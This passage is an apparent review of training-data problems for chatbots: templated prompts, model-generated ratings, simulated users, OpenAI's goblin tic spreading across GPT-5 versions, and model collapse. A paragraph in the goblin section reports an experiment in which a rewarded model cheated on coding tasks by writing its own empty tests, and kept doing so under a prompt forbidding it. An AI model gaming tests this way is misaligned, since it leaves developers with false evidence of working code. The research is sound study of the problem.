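Once the template's share passes one third, training favours the specialist, even though it is worse for everyone except the owner of the script.

A developer can prevent this by limiting the number of copies. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, grouped WildChat prompts by their first 100 characters and kept at most five from each group. If 400 of 1,000 conversations come from one template, a cap of five leaves 605 conversations and reduces the template's share to 0.8%, so the all-rounder wins again.

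The largest template in WildChat makes up 6% of the dataset, far less than a third. But templates that ask for similar things can add up, and two of the top ten concern recipes and another two concern job adverts. If a company retrains every few hours on fresh data, as Cursor does, one script could also supply most of a batch during a burst, even if its share over the year is tiny.

The example also assumes that the model can't be good at both kinds of task. A large model often can be, and then the extra copies mostly waste compute. According to *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts how well a model will do after further training, datasets with many near-duplicates tend to change the weights little because their gradients are nearly identical. In reinforcement learning, the copies can become useless, because once the model succeeds at a template every time, the reward $r$ equals the baseline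 $b$ and the update in the first section is zero.

### Crowding, leaks and silence

Templated prompts also reduce the number of rare requests in a training sample. Suppose a developer can train on only 100,000 conversations and picks them at random from a log. A request made in one of every 10,000 human conversations would appear about ten times in the sample if the log had no scripted conversations, and about six times if scripts produced 39% of the log.

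Repeated prompts can also inflate test results. Developers usually set aside part of a log for testing. If they pick 10% of conversations at random and a template has 50 copies, the chance that all the copies end up on the same side of the split is about 0.5% ($0.9^{50}$), so the model will almost certainly be tested on a prompt very close to one it was trained on. Naous, Laban and colleagues put all conversations from one user on the same side, which helps when a script runs from a single address but not when many people use the same template. Shared templates are one reason to remove near-duplicates before splitting the log.

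Zheng and colleagues warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M may also contain questions from two popular outside benchmarks, MT-Bench and MMLU. Part of their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that prompts there often recur within a month and from one month to the next. A model can learn these patterns and rise in the ranking without improving much at anything else.

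Scripts seldom submit ratings. Chen and colleagues treated 119 visitor identifiers on compar:IA as automated because each had started more than 20 conversations in a single day. These identifiers accounted for 14,893 conversations, about 4% of those in the site's standard modes, but produced almost no votes.

A developer who treats silence as satisfaction would count nearly all such conversations as successes. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a script that resends its prompt after a network fault looks just like a dissatisfied user repeating a request.

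### Does removing duplicates make a better model?

The best controlled evidence here comes from web pages rather than chats. *Primus* (2025), a paper presenting training data on cybersecurity, compared two equal samples of web text, about 230 million tokens each, one with duplicates removed and one with them left in. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did significantly better on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity when trained for two passes on the sample without duplicates than when trained for two passes on the other. Because the samples were the same size, the likely reason is that the model saw more distinct material.

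Removing more duplicates doesn't always help, though. Primus also reports that FineWeb, a huge collection of web text, gave better results when duplicates were removed within each snapshot of the web than when they were removed across all snapshots. Its multilingual successor, *FineWeb2* (2025), kept one copy of each duplicated document but recorded how many there had been, to test showing widely copied documents to the model more often. The number of copies can be useful because a page that many sites reproduce may be better than average, and a prompt that many people paste may reflect a common need.

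The evidence on chat logs is more limited. Zhao, Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on raw WildChat conversations. It scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, slightly above Meta's chat version (6.26) and Vicuna (6.13), another open model of the same size. An unfiltered log can evidently produce a decent chatbot. But those conversations ended in July 2023, more than a year before the big bursts of templates, and the researchers had no filtered version for comparison.

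### The case for keeping automated requests

A prompt that a program filled in from a template can still serve a real need. Somebody wanted the recipes in French, and other people presumably cooked from them. A developer that sells its model to businesses has good reason to want it to do such jobs well. Capping the number of conversations per template keeps a few examples of each job in the training data, while deleting all templated conversations would remove them.

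Scripts can give cleaner signals than people when a program can check the result. One of the top ten WildChat templates asks the model to rewrite ingredients as a numeric quantity, a unit and a description. A few lines of code can test whether an answer follows that format, whereas a person may thank the model politely even when it fails. Kongsilp's small model likewise learned far more reliably from the shop's own score than from what the shoppers wrote.

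However, the check covers only the format. "200 g flour" would pass even if the recipe called for 300 g, so a model trained on this check alone could learn to write well-formatted lists with the wrong amounts. The developer also needs to receive the result of the check. WildChat contains the scripts' requests and the model's answers, but no record of whether the answers worked.

### Ratings that come from models

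Paying people for ratings doesn't guarantee human judgment. A rater who is paid by the task can paste the two answers being compared into a chatbot and submit its choice. Developers often check rating quality by measuring agreement between raters, but raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree more than those who judge for themselves, so chatbot use could look like an improvement in quality. Occasional questions with known answers would catch careless raters, but not those whose chatbot gets the answers right.

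Many developers use a model instead of people to rate conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether a chatbot had completed, partly completed or failed the user's task. They then labelled 300 WildChat conversations themselves, 100 from each of the model's three verdicts. Its verdicts matched one researcher's labels 52% of the time and the other's 39%.

Even the two authors agreed with each other on only 62% of conversations, and the sample contained far more supposed failures than usual. With the normal mix of verdicts, they estimate that the model would agree with them on 72% and 81% of conversations.

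Much of the disagreement came from conversations without a real task, such as those where the user typed only "Hi". The model tended to label these incomplete, so its labels partly measured how concrete the request was. Using them as a reward would penalise the chatbot when users made small talk.

### Simulated users

A simulated user can supply both the prompts and the ratings. Developers usually create one by telling an ordinary chatbot to play a user, but chatbots explain their requests more clearly than real users do. Naous, Laban and colleagues instead trained a model on users' messages in WildChat, so that it would reveal its request gradually and less clearly. In their tests, GPT-4o solved 74.6% of coding and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when the trained model did.

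When playing a user, GPT-4o also had a narrower vocabulary. Its opening messages scored 74% on a measure of word variety, compared with 94% for real users and 95% for the specially trained model. Models that were better assistants were worse at simulating users. A developer who relies on assistants to simulate users risks training a product for customers who are unusually clear and rather similar to one another.

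Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained simulated users to rate each answer from 1 to 5 before replying. To create the training data, they used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate guesses about what users in WildChat conversations had thought. They then compared the simulated ratings with those real people gave in 909 other conversations, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement.

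| Simulated user | Writing documents | Maths tutoring | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, told to play a user | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 4 billion parameters, trained on WildChat | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 27 billion parameters, told to play a user | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 27 billion parameters, trained on WildChat | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The correlations are weak, especially for documents, where quality is more a matter of taste.

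Even so, such ratings can be good enough to train on. The team used the smaller simulated users to train an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on real users' requests, each with a checklist of requirements. The assistant met 28.8% of the requirements before this training, 41.4% after training with ratings from the simulated user trained on WildChat, and 40.5% after training with ratings from the one that was only told to play a user. The difference between the last two results is small enough to be due to chance.

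The ratings matched people's poorly but were still very useful, probably partly because many of the errors were random and averaged out, as in the first section. The assistant was also so weak that almost any sensible reward would have improved it. A stronger assistant would have fewer obvious faults to fix, and the raters' biases would matter more. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the ratings that the better simulated user learned from and checked the final answers, so the result doesn't show that people would see the same improvement.

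### Votes on public rankings

Bots that ask questions but don't vote, like most of those on compar:IA, waste a ranking site's money without changing its ranking much. But the rule that identified them would miss a bot that voted in a few conversations a day, so a small number of votes may still be automated. Deliberate manipulation is another risk, since *LLM Hypnosis* showed that one user's ratings can change a model for everyone.

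Repeated prompts can also distort votes that people cast honestly. From March 2026, compar:IA saved money by sometimes reusing a stored answer when a visitor typed the same opening prompt as an earlier visitor. A new answer appeared gradually as the model wrote it and typically took 4.3 seconds to finish, while a stored one typically appeared in 0.3 seconds.

Chen and colleagues found that answers fared worse when they appeared at once, though the site's designers had expected speed to help, if anything. They identified 265 texts that had received votes both as new answers and as stored ones, which appeared at once. Excluding ties, these texts won 57% of their votes when new and 29% when stored. Voters were also more likely to call the same text superficial or incorrect when it was stored.

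A reward model trained on these votes would be given identical answers that were approved one day and rejected the next. With only the text as input, it could not account for the change. People cast the votes, but the votes differed because a program had detected a repeated prompt.

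## The goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

Automated input can also come from inside the company that trains the model. In late 2025 ChatGPT began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often, usually as metaphors in answers about other subjects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) follows this habit through several versions of GPT-5. The company traced the habit to a reward it had designed, and believes that reusing its models' answers as training examples helped pass it on. The fault was mostly harmless, but it is unusually easy to track because anyone with the logs can count how often the creatures' names appear.

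### From a verbal tic to an investigation

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so the words may still have been rare. The company didn't find the increases alarming at the time.

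Staff and users noticed a much bigger increase with GPT-5.4, in early 2026. OpenAI now found that the creatures were concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several optional personalities in ChatGPT. In the system prompt for Nerdy, OpenAI asked the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

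PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives figures from OpenAI's chart of how mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in mentions of "goblin" |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. The prompt explains part of the pattern, since a model told to be playful will probably use more whimsical metaphors. But the prompt can't explain why Nerdy's mentions multiplied by about 40 in two versions, unless OpenAI had also rewritten it. The company suspected that something in its personality training was amplifying the habit.

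### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The task had to be the same because a fantasy story will mention goblins more often than tax advice will, and might also earn a different reward for unrelated reasons.

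The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the difference in scores was, though even a small difference can add up over many tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. If the datasets were independent and the reward had no bias either way, 16 or more of 21 would favour the creature words only a little more than 1% of the time.

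It is less certain that the reward responded to the words themselves. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in the same answer and scoring it again, but it doesn't report doing so. Either way, training would have made goblins more common. The difference matters for the fix, because a reward for playfulness could encourage another verbal tic once the goblins were gone.

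OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the Nerdy reward. The reward was automated in the sense that training applied it to outputs as the model generated them, and a judge model probably calculated it.

### Why goblins appeared without the Nerdy setting

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But ChatGPT's personalities are different instructions to the same model, so an update made under one prompt can change what the model writes under another.

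To check for this, OpenAI tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose over the same period by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the model has a probability $p$ of using "goblin" at some point in an answer, and training raises the word's score by the same amount $c$ under every prompt. The new probability $p'$ then satisfies

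$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{c}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $c = 2.3$, the odds rise about tenfold. A probability of 0.5% under the Nerdy prompt becomes about 4.8%, and 0.005% under another prompt becomes about 0.05%. The relative increase is nearly the same, although most goblins still appear under Nerdy. Real training doesn't shift every prompt equally, but this example shows that a habit can increase across all prompts even when most instances of it appear under one.

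The figures for released models fit this less well. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% for Nerdy but only 64% for the default personality. Other training, or differences in what people asked, may have limited the rise in the default personality. OpenAI doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures. It also doesn't report a comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward, so its conclusion that the habit spread from Nerdy training is a well-supported inference, not the result of a controlled experiment.

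Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the habit in a controlled experiment with small open models. They trained the models to imitate answers containing "goblin" under one system prompt, then tested them under others. How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, trained under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. A model trained under a prompt called Playful Mentor mentioned goblins 62 percentage points more often under that prompt than under the others, so most of the habit was limited to the training prompt.

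The researchers' explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. To measure how far each prompt moved a model from this default, they averaged its internal activations over 10,000 web texts and compared the averages. They did this before training 120 models on four habits, including flattery and cheating on coding tests. Habits learned under prompts closer to the default generally spread further. The average correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and how well the habit stayed confined to that prompt was 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other.

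Earlier training also affected how far the habit spread. In some runs, the models first learned the goblin habit with no special prompt, then were trained on it again under another prompt. The gap in the habit between the training prompt and the others fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. This was partly because these models already talked about goblins under every prompt, but the second round also raised the habit about equally under all prompts. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, the effects of Nerdy training would have spread more easily once the default style included some creature language.

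These goblin models learned by imitation, whereas OpenAI's Nerdy training used a reward. A separate experiment by Zhao and colleagues also used a reward. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for solving programming problems but let it pass by writing its own empty test. After training under a single prompt, the model cheated 49.8% of the time under that prompt and 53.6% under one that explicitly forbade cheating. Rewarded habits can therefore spread to settings where they weren't rewarded, although how far they spread varies.

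### How the habit reached the next model

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that begins when training rewards a playful style. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word such as "goblin". Training makes those answers more likely, so the model uses the word more often. OpenAI then reuses some of the model's answers as training examples, and a model trained on them uses the word more readily.

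Developers commonly train models on answers that models have written. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern training as many rounds in which models write new answers, a reward model or judge scores them, and the developer trains on the results.

Imitation alone would mostly preserve a habit, but choosing training examples in a way that favors the habit makes it grow. If 1% of a model's answers mention goblins and a developer picks examples from them at random, about 1% of the examples will mention goblins too. If goblin answers are twice as likely to be picked as others, their share of the examples is about 2%. If the next model copies that share and the developer selects in the same way again, it reaches about 4%.

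OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI searched the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5 by imitation and found many containing the two words. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 had creature language to imitate, but OpenAI doesn't say how many examples there were, which model wrote them, or how many came from Nerdy conversations. It also doesn't report training a version of GPT-5.5 without those examples. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the problem, so it may also have included the Nerdy reward, even though the finished product had no Nerdy setting. OpenAI's account doesn't rule this out, and both causes could have contributed.

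### The part users played

The reward that stood out in the audit was one OpenAI had designed to produce a particular style, and the reused text came from the company's own models. Users may have enjoyed the goblins, but OpenAI's explanation does not attribute them to users' ratings, which makes the case different from GPT-4o's flattery a year earlier.

Users did help expose the fault. Their complaints about overfamiliarity led to the first count, and both they and OpenAI's staff noticed the larger increase in GPT-5.4. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that show up as a sudden change in a test score or training measurement. A test of correct answers wouldn't have caught the goblin habit, because a model could keep answering correctly while its metaphors became stranger.

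The case is also narrower than model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow repeated training on model-written text. OpenAI measured the spread of a few words and didn't report that the models had become less accurate or less varied overall.

### The repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in the "Thinking" version of GPT-5.4 dropped. Much of that drop would have happened even if the model hadn't changed. If Nerdy users had switched to other personalities and seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as other users, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds.

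The company also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data containing them. These changes address the cause but came too late for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's employees tested that model in Codex, they immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

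OpenAI therefore instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo reported on this instruction before OpenAI had explained it, and suggested that it was too specific to be random. Gizmodo also described a Google employee's chat logs, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 used "goblin" several times in one day.

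PC Gamer called the instruction a band-aid, which is fair for GPT-5.5 because the instruction did not change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction so that the model can mention the creatures again.

A strict word filter would discard legitimate stories about goblins and advice about pigeons, and it would miss any tic not on its list. Removing the reward is the more important change, because the reward could have kept reinforcing new tics after the old words were gone.

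Another option is to stop a habit from spreading during training. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour under its default prompt:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $s_0$ is the default prompt. The first term trains the new habit under the training prompt, and the second grows if the model's ordinary answers change. With this penalty, Llama-3.1-8B still mentioned goblins in 64.0% of answers under the training prompt, but the rate under the other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%.

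In the programming experiment, a similar penalty reduced cheating to 0.2% under the training prompt and zero under the other three prompts. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, close to the 45.4% from ordinary reinforcement learning and above the untrained model's 38.0%. One advantage over a word filter is that a developer wouldn't need to know in advance which habit to look for. But the tests used small models, and OpenAI hasn't reported trying the method.

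OpenAI says the investigation gave it new tools for auditing its models' behaviour. The company doesn't appear to have published goblin counts for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, which would show whether removing the reward and filtering the data ended the habit.

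## Models trained on text they generated themselves

The goblin habit probably spread in part because OpenAI trained a new model on answers from earlier ones. Early experiments with this practice produced something like model collapse, in which, many people fear, each generation will be worse than the last until the models are useless. But those experiments used conditions that developers can mostly avoid. In experiments from October 2026, nearly all the damage came from letting a model keep changing its own training text, rather than from the text being machine-written.

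### The experiment that made model collapse famous

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature, made the idea widely known. The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it generate another, and repeated this for up to nine generations.

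Every model was tested on real Wikipedia text and scored by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, which trained only on generated text, lost 20 to 28 points of that improvement. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly.

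Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a plausible but muddled paragraph about architecture. Given the same passage, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare material, the "tails" of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety. They attribute both to three kinds of error that build up over generations: each dataset is a finite sample, the model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training is imperfect.

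The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation instead of picking tokens at random. This probably made the results worse, because rare phrases had less chance of reaching the next generation. They also tried penalising repetition, in case repeated phrases were the whole problem, but this doubled the perplexity.

### Why variety shrinks

The simplest case doesn't involve a language model. Suppose someone measures the heights of $n$ people and fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to them. They then discard the measurements, draw $n$ new heights at random from the curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat.

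The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, which measures how spread out the heights are, is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2.$$

On average this comes out slightly too low, because the sample mean $\bar{x}$ lies closer to the sampled heights than the true mean does. Its expected value is $(1 - 1/n)$ times the true variance, so after $k$ rounds

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^{k}\sigma_0^2.$$

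With $n = 100$, about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 rounds. With $n = 1{,}000$, about 90% remains.

Dividing by $n - 1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias but doesn't prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the expected variance then stays constant, yet the variance in every run still goes to zero. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. If one round raises the variance by half and the next cuts it by half, $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ of the starting value remains. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while most runs shrink. For $n = 100$, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds with the correction and about 13% without it.

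As the curve narrows, its centre also drifts, because each round adds a new sampling error to the old ones. With the maximum-likelihood estimate and $n = 100$, after 100 rounds the mean is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation away from its starting value.

Rare words disappear in a similar way. A word that appears once in a 1,000-word text has a 37% chance of being absent from a random 1,000-word sample with the same word frequencies. If it is absent, no later generation can bring it back. Suresh and colleagues prove that a word appearing $\lambda$ times in the original text has at least a $1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$ chance of surviving $k$ generations. After ten generations, that is at least 39% for a word that appeared five times and over 99.9% for one that appeared 100 times. By the same logic, a model is more likely to lose the fact that 1900 was not a leap year than the fact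 that leap years usually come every four years.

The number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to $n$, so collapse takes a long time when the samples are large. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Position* that in a similarly simple model, with as much text as the public internet contains, people could train trillions of models before noticing collapse. Larger samples therefore make sampling error less worrying, but they don't reduce the other two kinds of error, which come from the model and its training.

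### Keeping the original data

In the bell-curve example, the person threw away the real measurements after the first round, which developers have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding the earlier data each round with keeping it, so that every new model trains on the original data plus everything generated since.

For linear regression, they could calculate the difference exactly. If $c$ is the error of the first model, the errors after $n$ rounds are

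$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c.$$

When data accumulate, the batch added in round $i$ makes up $1/i$ of the training set. This scales the effect of its noise by $1/i$, and so scales its contribution to the squared error by $1/i^2$.

| Round | Error when data are replaced | Error when data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
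| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | 1.64 |

Language models behaved similarly. The team trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Every model got worse over the generations when generated stories replaced the old ones, but when they were added to the old ones, test loss stayed flat or fell slightly. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the team tried replacing the old stories with a set of new ones as large as the accumulated set. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

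GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was also synthetic. It protected the models because it was a fixed collection that they hadn't influenced, not because humans had written it.

Accumulation worked less well for one kind of image model. The model's error kept rising, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the faces it generated lost details such as glasses.

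### What counts as collapse?

In the table above, the error from accumulated data rises by at most 64%. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, the loss of rare cases, the loss of nearly all variety, and the appearance of material the real data would never contain.

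In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the model had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same figure that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

The Nature paper has a similar problem. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity in an earlier version of its language-model experiment rose at first, then fell back and settled 12.5–50% above the first model's. This isn't collapse under several of the definitions. They also found that the error in the paper's bell-curve theorem grows without limit because the mean wanders, not because rare cases are lost.

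Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect synthetic text to ruin future models, but they do expect some rare material to disappear, which may disadvantage minority groups in particular. Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so their assessment isn't neutral, though readers can check the eight definitions against the papers.

Theoretical work by Dohmatob and colleagues, summarised in *Context Collapse* (2026), supports the pessimistic view. It finds that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Estimating a simple average shows how such a small share can matter. Suppose 0.1% of the data comes from a flawed source whose average is off by one standard deviation. The estimate will be off by 0.001 standard deviations however much data the developer collects. Random error falls to that level only after about a million examples,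 so the bias would not show up in a small study, but it might when a company trains on trillions of tokens.

This is consistent with the results on accumulation, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data keeps helping, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing from one generation to the next.

The broad definition is still in use. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) applies the term "model collapse" to any decline as developers use more synthetic data, and calls collapse inevitable for models trained only on such data.

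### When nobody can tell which text is real

Developers who collect text from the web often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) studied this situation in November, again with normal distributions, in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. In each round, an unlabeled share $\alpha_t$ of the new data comes from the current model and the rest is real. All data from earlier rounds stay in the training set.

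They proved that the estimates converge to the truth if, and only if,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty,$$

where $n_t$ is the size of the new batch and $N_{t+1}$ is the size of the pool after adding it. Each term is the amount of new real data as a share of the whole pool. If batches stay the same size, their share of the pool falls roughly as $1/t$. Even with only 1% real data per batch, the sum behaves like $0.01 \times (1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots)$, which grows without limit. The share of real data can even fall towards zero, provided it does so slowly enough.

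Convergence can take a very long time, though. While less than half of each batch is generated, the estimate of the mean improves about as fast as it would with purely real data. Above half, it improves more slowly, and the slowdown grows without limit as the generated share approaches 100%. The paper's equations imply that when batches are 90% generated, halving the squared error eventually takes about 32 times as many total rounds, compared with twice as many for real data. Detecting and removing generated text is still worthwhile, even if the theorem guarantees convergence without it.

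Turgeman and Tirer also saw a similar pattern in an image generator, but they didn't test language models.

### Collapse caused by a random seed

Some language-model experiments have made collapse look faster than it is. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced the rapid loss of variety in its runs to a setting in vLLM, a popular program for running models.

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and a number called a seed determines the random draws. If a researcher gives vLLM one seed for a whole batch, every request gets the same draws. If the draws favour a certain word at the third step, for example, that word appears there in many unrelated texts. Training on these texts makes the word more likely. If the next generation uses the same seed, the same draws favour it again.

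When every request used the same fixed random seed, the share of distinct four-word sequences in a 1.6-billion-parameter model's output fell from 98% to 15% in three generations. When the shared seed changed each generation, the share ended at about 95%, and with a separate seed for every request it stayed above 99%. Seven models from five families all lost most of their variety under the fixed seed but kept it with separate seeds.

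With separate seeds, five of the eight models tested still drifted slowly, as theory predicts. The other three became incoherent within three generations while their variety scores stayed high, so a developer who only counted distinct phrases would have missed the incoherence.

Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in the released data of one published study of collapse. This fault probably doesn't explain the Nature results, since ordinary beam search makes no random draws.

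### A model that learns while it writes

In all these experiments, one model generates a whole dataset before the next model trains on it. Test-time training, described in the first section, can make this loop much shorter, because the model updates some of its weights while it is still writing. Luo, Li and Ghanem studied this case in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, published in October 2026.

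Their models began with about 8,000 tokens from a real book and then generated 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens each. Along the way, the researchers paused them to test how well they predicted later passages from the same book. The models didn't learn from these tests. The main comparison had three conditions:

- The model learned from each chunk it wrote, and the updated model wrote the next one.
- The model read the chunks it wrote but discarded what it would have learned from them.
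- The model learned from every chunk, but a frozen copy of the original model wrote them all.

The table shows how much worse the models became at predicting the book, compared with reading without learning. Values are in nats, the natural-logarithm unit used for the loss in the first section.

| Condition | 125 million parameters | 760 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from its own output | 3.01 | 6.00 |
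| Reading its own output without learning | 0 | 0 |
| Learning from a frozen model's output | 0.05 | 0.07 |

An increase of 3.01 nats means that the model typically gave the correct next token about a twentieth of the probability it otherwise would have. Freezing the writer removed 98.3% of this increase in the smaller model and 98.8% in the larger one. In both conditions with learning, the model trained on synthetic text after every chunk, but its updates could change the text it learned from next in only one of them.

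The size of the updates doesn't explain the result either. In a separate comparison, the weights moved least from their starting point when the model learned from itself, more when it learned from the frozen copy, and most when it learned from real text, even though real text improved its predictions.

The damage built up slowly. Early in the stream, the model that learned from its own text performed about as well as the one that only read. By the end, its text scored 99% on a measure of repetition, compared with 2% for the model that only read. To test whether such text does harm just by being in the context, Luo and colleagues gave some of it to a model that hadn't written it. Reading the text raised that model's loss by 1.6 nats, and learning from it raised the loss by another 2.3.

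The harm varied widely around the average. When the team replayed late passages from 24 generated streams, the typical passage did almost no harm, but a few did a great deal, and the worst all came from four of the streams. A company that gave each user a separately updated model might therefore see most of the models work well while a few went badly wrong.

A 3-billion-parameter model lost much less, 0.40 nats. The three models had different training histories, so this doesn't establish that larger models are safer. The problem also affects models that weren't built for test-time training. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, lost 1.23 nats when it learned from its own output with a standard training algorithm, but the same settings improved its predictions when it learned from real text.

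### How much real text, and how often?

Next, Luo and colleagues replaced some of the 105 generated chunks with passages from a book. The model continued to learn from both. This experiment used the smallest model and a separate set of longer books.

| Real chunks out of 105 | Longest run of generated chunks | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 100% |
| 5, evenly spaced | 17 | 87% |
| 11, evenly spaced | 8 | 37% |
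| 21, evenly spaced | 4 | 7% |
| 33, evenly spaced | 3 | 6% |
| 33, grouped in bursts | 12 | 60% |

The spacing of real text mattered more than the amount. Eleven evenly spaced chunks of it worked better than three times as many in bursts, apparently because even spacing kept the model from writing more than eight chunks in a row. Once the model's longest run was down to four chunks, adding more real text made little difference.

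Theories based only on the share of real data can't explain this effect. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, the long-run outcome depends on the total contribution of fresh data, but a learner that updates itself constantly can go badly wrong before the next batch arrives.

### Testing each update on independent text

Instead of controlling the mixture, a developer can check what each update does. Luo and colleagues call their method Settlement. It holds a proposed change $\delta$ to the weights $W$ in reserve, takes a passage $q$ of real text that played no part in producing the change, and computes

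$$A = L(q; W) - L(q; W + \delta),$$

where $L$ is the loss. It keeps the change only if $A$ is zero or higher, meaning that the model predicts the independent passage at least as well as before.

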